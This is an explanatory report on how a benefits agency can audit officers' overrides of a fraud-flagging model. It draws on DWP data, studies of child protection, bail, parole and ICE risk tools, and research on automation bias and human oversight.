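These limits assume that the software allocates flags to officers at random from the same pool. If a team leader gives the hardest files to her most experienced colleague, that officer's override rate will partly reflect the difficulty of the files. The officer who noticed the four-weekly wages problem would probably also appear on the chart as an outlier, because she caught a fault that her colleagues missed. If she released 23 of those 26 flags and 10 per cent of her other 174, she would have about 40 releases out of 200.

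The risk unit should therefore start by talking with officers about their cases, since the agency has promised not to use the log to rate performance. An officer with no releases may have had easy files, or nobody may have told her that she can disagree with the model. If the agency can't allocate all its flags at random, it could allocate one in ten that way and use those for comparisons.

Offices are harder to compare because they serve different areas. A large office has so many flags that its limits become very narrow, so small local differences can push it outside them. Statisticians who monitor British hospitals had the same problem because they could never fully adjust for how ill each hospital's patients were. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's assessment of university research, explains that the statisticians widened the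 limits so that the funnel eventually stops narrowing.

The same variation can look small or large depending on who describes it. DWP's *Variation in the Universal Credit sanction rate between jobcentres* (2025) compared about 700 local offices by the share of claimants who had their benefit cut for breaking its conditions. More than 80 per cent of the offices had a rate between 4 and 8 per cent, and the department called the variation low. The think tank IPPR had earlier described differences between jobcentres as a "postcode lottery" in *Revealed*.

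Either description is defensible, since 8 per cent is twice 4 per cent. The figures aren't enough to settle the matter, because the department had no reliable count of how many claimants staff had referred for a sanction. An office might have a high rate because it refers more people or because decision-makers accept fewer of the claimants' explanations. Staffing can also change the rate, which peaked in August 2017 after the department assigned more decision-makers to clear a backlog.

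### What the log cannot show

Override rates measure how often officers disagree with the model, but not how often they are right to. Two offices could each release 10 per cent of flagged payments, one choosing the right payments and the other the wrong ones. DWP's check has a similar problem because it counted a referral as correct whenever an official refused the payment. If officials were too quick to refuse a particular group, the model would look more accurate for that group than it was. DWP tries to keep officials' judgement independent by not showing them the risk score or telling them that the model sent the case, but they can still make the wrong decision.

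The log also leaves out payments that the model never flagged, so DWP sends officials a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, mixed with high-risk ones so that officials can't assume every case is suspicious. Officials found fraud 2.9 times as often among the model's referrals as in this control sample. For benefits as a whole, the department estimates fraud and error by checking samples of payments, and the benefits it sampled in 2025–26 made up 91 per cent of its spending, according to the National Audit Office.

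Sampling can also reveal mistakes that fraud models are not designed to detect. The department estimated that its own errors and those of other public bodies led to £1.2 billion in underpayments that year. A model built to catch overpayments would be unlikely to flag someone who receives too little, so that person wouldn't appear in the log however carefully the agency kept it.

Small groups cause a different problem because their rates are less reliable. In DWP's analysis, the model was 49 times as likely to refer people aged 66 and over as people aged 35 to 44. The department advised caution about this result because the older group made up only 0.1 per cent of the data and consisted of people in unusual circumstances. If the benefits agency released 3 of 30 flags for a small language group, the group's release rate would be 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and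 27 per cent. The agency could combine several months of data. It could also read all 30 files, which would take less than a day and might be more informative.

### Getting a second opinion

In a blind second review, another officer re-decides a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision or the model's score. She should have the file as it was on the day of the first decision. About one flag in ten ends in a release, so a simple random sample of 400 would contain only about 40 releases. The agency would do better to draw 200 releases and 200 holds, then weight the results to match the proportions in the full record.

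Simple agreement rates overstate consistency here. Two officers who each released 10 per cent of flags at random would still agree on 82 per cent of cases, because both would hold most of the payments. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. If the officers agreed on 85 per cent of cases, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

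The second reviewer also needs to be independent. Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation* (2026) reported DWP's admission that auditors who checked the quality of benefit assessment reports were seconded from the private companies involved. In the benefits agency, reviewers should come from another office and not answer to the manager whose team they are checking. Two officers with the same training can still make the same mistake, so someone with legal expertise should read the cases they disagree on and a few they agree on.

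Appeals provide an outside judgement on whether a decision was right, but the decisions people appeal are a skewed sample. Nobody appeals against a payment that arrived on time, so the agency learns almost nothing from appeals about payments it released by mistake. Many people whose payments it wrongly held won't appeal either, particularly if they can't read the letter or the money eventually arrives. If men and women win the same share of appeals but women appeal half as often, the agency may be leaving many more mistakes about women uncorrected.

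The cleanest way to test consistency is to give several officers the same files, so that case mix can't explain differences in their decisions. If 30 officers each decide the same 20 files at 15 minutes a file, the exercise takes 150 hours. If 16 officers release a file and 14 hold it, the rule is probably unclear. The agency can also give different officers two versions of a file that differ only in the name, to see whether they treat an Anglo-Australian name differently from a Vietnamese one. Because officers know they are being tested, the exercise measures how they understand the rules better than how they behave on a busy day.

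### Holding data about protected characteristics

An agency can't compare groups unless it knows who belongs to them. Removing a characteristic from a model doesn't ensure that it refers groups at similar rates. After a visit to DWP, the IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the advances model. Yet the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, presumably because other information about their claims differs. DWP could detect this only because it knew claimants' nationality.

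DWP knew much less about other characteristics. Claimants can choose whether to answer equality questions, and the department uses the answers only if at least 70 per cent of the relevant group respond. Too few of the people flagged by the model had answered, so age was the only characteristic protected by British equality law that the department could measure. The threshold is reasonable because people who answer may differ from people who don't, but the groups most reluctant to give the government their details may never get a fairness check as a result.

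DWP examined nationality, reported illness and whether people claimed as a couple, but warned that none of these could stand in for a protected characteristic. It had been less cautious in an internal analysis from February 2024, which found statistically significant disparities for all the protected characteristics analysed and counted disability and marital status among them, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

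Few figures have been published. In October 2026 an MP asked for the rates at which AI models referred claims for investigation, and the outcomes, by protected characteristic. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and gave no rates. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The MP's question applies equally to these reviews, whether or not they count as fraud investigations.

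The law limits what agencies may do with this sort of data. EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" such as ethnicity, health and religion, though not to age or sex. In July 2026 the European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows organisations that use AI systems to process these categories in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and the organisation must meet several conditions:

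- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- technical limits prevent reuse, with strong security such as replacing names with codes
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access
- no other party receives or sees the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- its records explain why it needed the data

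Article 4a permits such checks but doesn't oblige anyone to carry them out. This article therefore allows an agency that doesn't want to know the results to leave the data uncollected. The ban on sharing could also make it difficult to bring in a university or the supplier, so the agency would need its own analysts.

The European Commission had proposed a looser test, requiring only that the processing be necessary. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and Parliament both raised this to "strictly necessary". The EU's data protection bodies had recommended the stricter wording in January, as the National Law Review reported. The digital rights network EDRi was still unhappy, and its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists special category data among the areas in which the new law "weakens or complicates safeguards". The worry is understandable,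 because a list of benefit recipients by ethnicity or illness could do great damage if it leaked or a later government used it for another purpose. But without such data, a model could disadvantage the same people for years without anybody being able to prove it.

In Australia, the Privacy Act 1988 generally requires a person's consent before an agency collects sensitive information such as ethnicity or health, unless an exception applies. The benefits agency could collect this information through a voluntary survey of a random sample of recipients, whether or not the model had flagged them, and explain that the answers won't affect their payments. It should store the answers separately from the case files and link the two with a code. Officers should never see the answers, and reviewers should normally see only totals.

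### Acting on a finding

If blind reviewers disagree with most of the 44 releases by the officer who stood out, she probably needs training or a clearer explanation of what the flags mean. If they agree with her, her colleagues may need the training instead.

When many officers disagree about the same test file, the agency should change the guidance before it retrains anyone. It could, for example, make the hand-check for four-weekly wages a permanent rule. The reviewer can then use a similar test file a few months later to check whether officers have started to agree.

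If officers are consistent but the mistaken flags fall mostly on one group, as in the example of women and men, the agency needs to fix the model. It might correct an input, raise the flagging threshold for income mismatches, or train a new version on better data. Retraining can repeat officials' old mistakes if the model learns from the outcomes of past requests, as DWP's does according to its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Before switching, the agency should run both versions on the same past payments and compare the mistaken flags in each group.

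The benefits agency also has to decide whether to keep using the old version in the meantime. DWP judged it reasonable to continue, citing the short delays, human review of every referral and the model's success in finding fraud. In a letter to MPs, DWP put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused after the model flagged them. The benefits agency would need a stronger justification, because its model can leave people without income for weeks.

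Some findings require the agency to reopen past cases. If the model is at fault, the agency can search for everyone with the same kind of flag, as it did for people with four-weekly wages. Inconsistency between officers is harder to fix, because the log may show that two similar recipients got different results but not which one was correct. Blind reviewers would have to decide those cases again, starting with the ones where the agency held payments.

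## What records of overrides have shown

An officer who overrides a model may be correcting its mistake or making one of her own. Researchers have tried to find out which by linking officials' decisions to later outcomes, such as a new arrest or a child's admission to hospital. Most of the studies below come from American courts and child protection agencies. They mainly use records from the 2010s, when the tools were fairly simple risk scores.

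### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing a risk score to staff who answer its child protection hotline. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be placed in care is high enough, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without one.

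A technical fault caused workers to see some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score shown with the correct score in 11,802 reports. Workers sent an investigator in 66 per cent of all cases with a mandatory label, but in only 57 per cent of those given the label by mistake.

They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of reports whose correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions seem to have been sound, because among the families they investigated in this range, the county later provided services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

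The workers did take the tool into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have received a mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still look up the original records, where the family's history was correct, and that they had learned the job without a score. Because the study looked back at past decisions, it couldn't test either explanation. Staff who have only worked with the tool might do worse.

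The findings are less encouraging for a benefits agency than they first appear. A wrongly flagged payment has a score that is too high, and the call workers showed little sign of noticing such scores except at the very top of the range. Even there, most families mistakenly labeled mandatory were still investigated.

### A racial gap and a reversed ranking

Another team used the county's records to ask whether workers made the tool's decisions more or less equal. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every child whom the tool rated high-risk:

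| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Workers' overrides removed more than half of the racial gap the tool would have produced. The remaining gap was about the same size as before the tool was introduced, so the overrides mostly kept the tool from making an existing disparity worse. The comparison is a little unfair to the tool because the hypothetical rule would also have investigated more children of both races.

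These results come from a second analysis. After Stapleton and colleagues finished their original paper, the county told them that it used a different dataset for its own analysis, and that the identifier they had relied on sometimes confused one child with another. They reran everything with the new data. The racial gaps changed little, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0 per cent of children and workers using it for 46.5 per cent. In the second, the tool was correct for 48.4 per cent and the workers for 50.4 per cent. The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

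An agency could easily make the same mistake with its own log. Before comparing officers with the model, it should decide which cases count and check that each case number belongs to one person.

### Advice that helped without being followed

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in another US county, with a sample of 4,681. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed the latest reports and chose which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could also look at a score predicting whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams didn't have to look at the score or act on it, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

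Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them some of the work of reviewing a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed and whether a visit would help.

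An override log would not have shown most of this benefit. A reviewer who checked only whether teams investigated the high-scoring families might have concluded that the teams were ignoring the tool.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers using the score did better than the score alone would have. This estimate is less certain because the trial never tested the algorithm alone, since letting it decide for some families was legally and practically impossible. Racial, ethnic and income gaps in harm to children appeared to narrow, but not by a statistically significant amount, and only 4 per cent of the children were Black. The teams also discussed each case together, whereas an officer with a queue of flagged payments usually works alone.

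### Parole officers in Georgia

Parole officers in the US state of Georgia decide how closely to supervise people released from prison. A tool scores each person from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) looked at 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were near a boundary between two supervision levels. Officers overrode the tool in 26 per cent of these cases, choosing stricter supervision for 1,254 people and lighter supervision for 941.

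Assamidanov and Powell used the random assignment of officers to parolees to separate the effect of an override from the kind of person who received it. They found that stricter supervision led to fewer new arrests over three years, while lighter supervision had no significant effect. They read both results as favourable to officers, since the lighter overrides saved staff time with no apparent harm.

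That reading may be too generous. Closer supervision might reduce arrests even if the officers didn't pick the right people. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a modest increase in arrests. The study is a draft, and Powell works for the department whose officers it assesses.

White people made up 43 per cent of the cases in which officers followed the tool, but only 35 per cent of those in which they chose stricter supervision. This racial difference may have a good explanation, but a department that looked only at arrests would not notice it.

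### Bail judges who did worse than the tool

A bail judge decides whether someone who has been arrested can wait for trial at home. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A tool recommended release or detention in each case. Judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain. The records run from October 2016 to March 2020, when the city stopped using the tool because the pandemic had ended in-person interviews.

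These overrides are hard to evaluate for two reasons. A judge may depart from the tool simply because she is more lenient, which is not evidence of how well she predicts behaviour. And nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

To account for leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 miss a court date or are arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the tool scored as lowest risk would have done so, the judge's choices were worse than the tool's. Some of the tool's 80 were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They could do this because cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, and lenient judges had released similar people.

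On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a manager could not have told them apart from override rates alone. They differed in how they used information the tool didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted more strongly to irrelevant events. After hearing a case about someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more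 unrelated low-risk defendants.

The finding that 90 per cent of judges did worse than their model may not hold for benefits officers. These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything new. An officer who reads the file and can phone an employer has more information. The law also gave the judges a narrow goal that researchers could measure, which isn't true of many public decisions.

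### Judges with other goals

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using a risk score to identify nonviolent offenders they could divert from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. The share of eligible offenders who avoided jail barely changed, from 34 to 33 per cent, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). If judges had followed the tool, that share could have risen by as much as a quarter.

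Judges gave the score some weight. People who only just qualified for a diversion recommendation received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than people who only just missed it. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age was part of the explanation. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that following every recommendation would have put fewer people in jail overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

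An auditor who counted every departure from the tool as a mistake would have counted this leniency too. But the judges may have judged the risk correctly and disagreed with the tool's designers about how much it should matter, a question that a legislature can settle better than a statistician can. The judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores, which is harder to defend. Racial disparities didn't measurably increase across the state as a whole, but they did increase in the courts where judges responded most to the tool.

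Kentucky's median judge also overruled the default linked to the risk score about two-thirds of the time, according to the American Constitution Society. Even so, the advice changed judges' decisions. Judges could already see a prediction of each defendant's risk before June 2011, when the state began recommending that they not demand money bail from people at low or moderate risk. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent, although the predictions hadn't changed. In a later version of the paper, Albright (2025) accounted for judges who had probably ignored the predictions until then, and estimated the effect of the recommendation itself at 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases.

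Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant commits a crime.

White defendants in Kentucky gained more from the new advice than Black defendants with identical scores. In the 2024 version, Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. The Intercept (2020) reported an earlier finding that judges more often overrode a moderate score to set cash bail when the defendant was Black. The 2025 abstract doesn't mention race, so it is best to treat the cause as unsettled. The cause affects the remedy. If the gap lies between offices, an agency needs to get them to follow the same policy, whereas a gap within each officer's own decisions looks more like individual bias.

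### A tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk tool to help decide whom to detain during immigration proceedings. In the tool's first year, officers overrode nearly 22 per cent of its decisions. ICE changed the algorithm in 2014 and the rate fell to 7.6 per cent, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, which cites a 2015 government review. The rate may have fallen because the new version was more accurate, or just because it gave officers the answers they would have chosen anyway.

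In 2017 ICE changed its risk assessment tool so that it could no longer recommend release, only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. Officers followed recommendations to detain only slightly less often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they ordered a release instead.

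ICE had in effect made a new detention policy by changing a setting in its software. A reviewer who watched only the override rate could have missed the change, because officers kept agreeing with the tool most of the time. To catch it, the reviewer would have needed to track the tool's recommendations by month and version. Similarly, a benefits agency could lower its flagging threshold and double the number of held payments while officers confirmed the same share of flags.

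### Automation bias in public agencies

Automation bias can lead an official to miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In London, for example, police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022). Other research in Green's review found that the bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to check the system's work.

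Explanations don't reliably help either. In some of the experiments Green cites, they made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. This is a particular worry with language models. The payment model shows only a score and a short phrase, so an officer has to work out for herself whether the flag makes sense. A language model could give her three fluent paragraphs on why the recipient's earnings look suspicious. The studies of courts and hotlines don't show how she would respond, so an agency should test this with its own staff before relying on their review.

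Automation bias among civil servants is understudied. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found that few were concerned with it. They did find some evidence that officials follow an algorithm selectively, when it confirms what they already suspected, which they call the "just like I thought" phenomenon. An officer who did this could still have an ordinary override rate if she accepted flags on people she distrusts and released payments to everyone else.

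Zerilli and colleagues also found that officials may use an algorithm they distrust or decline to use one they trust. A staff survey about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what officials did.

Holding officials accountable for their decisions is often suggested as a remedy, and Zerilli and colleagues report that it seems to counteract some of the bias. The effect depends on what people expect to be blamed for. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Voters are less likely to hear about a harmless defendant kept in jail than about a released one who commits a crime. The judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and rates of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

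Some systems deliberately slow people down, for example by making them commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Such methods can reduce overreliance, but Zerilli and colleagues warn that staff may like a system less the more attention it demands. Officials can also rely on a system too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on "algorithm aversion", in which people abandon a useful tool after seeing it make a mistake.

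### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and documents about two American risk tools. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials be able to override the output, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that they all depend on oversight that, according to most of the evidence, people can't provide reliably.

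His more serious charge is that such policies make bad systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer any complaint about an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the output only a "second opinion". If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a frontline worker who had no say in the design, rather than on the executives who chose the system or the company that supplied it.

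Green similarly criticizes a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. He argues that if the court doubted the score was accurate and fair, it should have kept the score out of the courtroom until it improved. He also rejects the idea, found in some official guidance, that frequent disagreement with a tool shows human oversight is working, arguing that a tool in need of constant correction should be repaired or withdrawn.

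The bail research supports Green's view of how people use discretion, but the child protection research fits it less well. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception, and the randomised trial came later. In both counties, workers had their own information and experience in using it, which the bail judges mostly lacked. His conclusion looks too sweeping as a claim about all officials, but it is a sensible starting assumption for an agency with no evidence about its own.

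One reply to Green is that records can expose the failure he describes. The mid-Atlantic city had kept each recommendation, each decision and what happened next, so researchers could show that its judges were not correcting the tool's mistakes. An executive with similar figures will find it harder to say that human review protects everyone.

This reply works only if somebody analyses the records and can act on the result. Otherwise, an agency could cite an unread log as a safeguard to justify a bad system, as Green says it can with a human reviewer. A log also doesn't address his point about blame unless it records both who chose the flagging threshold and which officer decided the case.

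Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval. A log also can't provide that evidence in time, because it records overrides only once the algorithm is in use. The benefits agency could gather some of the evidence before launch by planting wrong flags in test files and counting how many its officers catch. If they catch almost none, the agency shouldn't tell the public that an officer checks every flag.

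### How to read an override rate

Officials in these studies departed from the advice at very different rates, and the rates are a poor guide to whether they were right to:

| Setting | Share of recommendations overridden | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline, mandatory labels | 34% | Workers overrode wrong labels more often |
| Georgia parole, scores near a boundary | 26% | Stricter supervision reduced arrests, lighter had no significant effect |
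| Mid-Atlantic bail | 18% | More missed court dates and new arrests on average |
| Virginia, recommendations to divert | More than half | No detectable gain in public safety |
| ICE detention, before and after the 2014 change | 22%, then 7.6% | Unknown |

A benefits agency can't tell from its override rate alone whether its model is good or its officers are thinking for themselves. Officers may override only 2 per cent of flags because the flags are nearly always right, because they have stopped reading the files, or because supervisors reverse their overrides. They may override 30 per cent because the model is poor, because they are pursuing a goal that its designers left out, or because each officer follows a different rule.

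The same-rate comparison from the bail study can help separate these. Suppose an officer releases 20 of her 200 flagged payments. The reviewer takes those 20 and the 20 with the lowest scores, which the model flagged with the least confidence. Blind reviewers then decide both sets again. If 16 of the officer's releases were correct and only 10 of the low-scoring payments deserved release, she is using information that the model's scores don't capture. If the figures are reversed, her overrides are doing harm, even though her override rate is the same 10 per cent. Twenty cases are too few to judge one person, though.

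When officers outperform the model, the agency should find out how. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching weaker judges to focus on relevant facts that the tool leaves out. If the better officers use a check that always gives the right answer, it may belong in the model. Adding it would then lower the override rate, because officers would have less to correct.
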